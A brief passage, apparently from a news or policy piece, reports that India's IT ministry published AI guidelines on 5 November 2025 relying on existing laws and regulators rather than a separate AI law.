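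India didn't take the advice. On 5 November 2025 its IT ministry published AI guidelines that relied on existing laws and regulators, and the ministry saw no need for a separate AI law yet.
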